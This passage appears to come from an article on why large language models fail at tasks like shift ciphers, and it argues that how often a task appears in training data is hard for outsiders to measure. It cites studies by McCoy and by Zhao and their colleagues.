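Identifying the cause of a failure requires knowing how often similar cases occurred in training, which developers seldom publish for large models. McCoy and colleagues used frequencies in public web text as a substitute, and these predicted performance well but imperfectly. A shift of 13 was by far the most common shift cipher in that text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test is from a large commercial model's undisclosed training data.

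Suppose such a model fails on one kind of puzzle. If its training text contained no puzzles of that kind, weights that solve them may have scored the same in training as weights that don't. If it contained a few, the model's capacity may have been better used for something else. If it contained millions, the weights more likely already fell short of the best available for the training data, unless the puzzle is too hard for the machine. A developer could count the puzzles and retrain the same layout with more of them. Outsiders can usually only compare one release with the next, and the layout, the data and the training method may all have changed between them.
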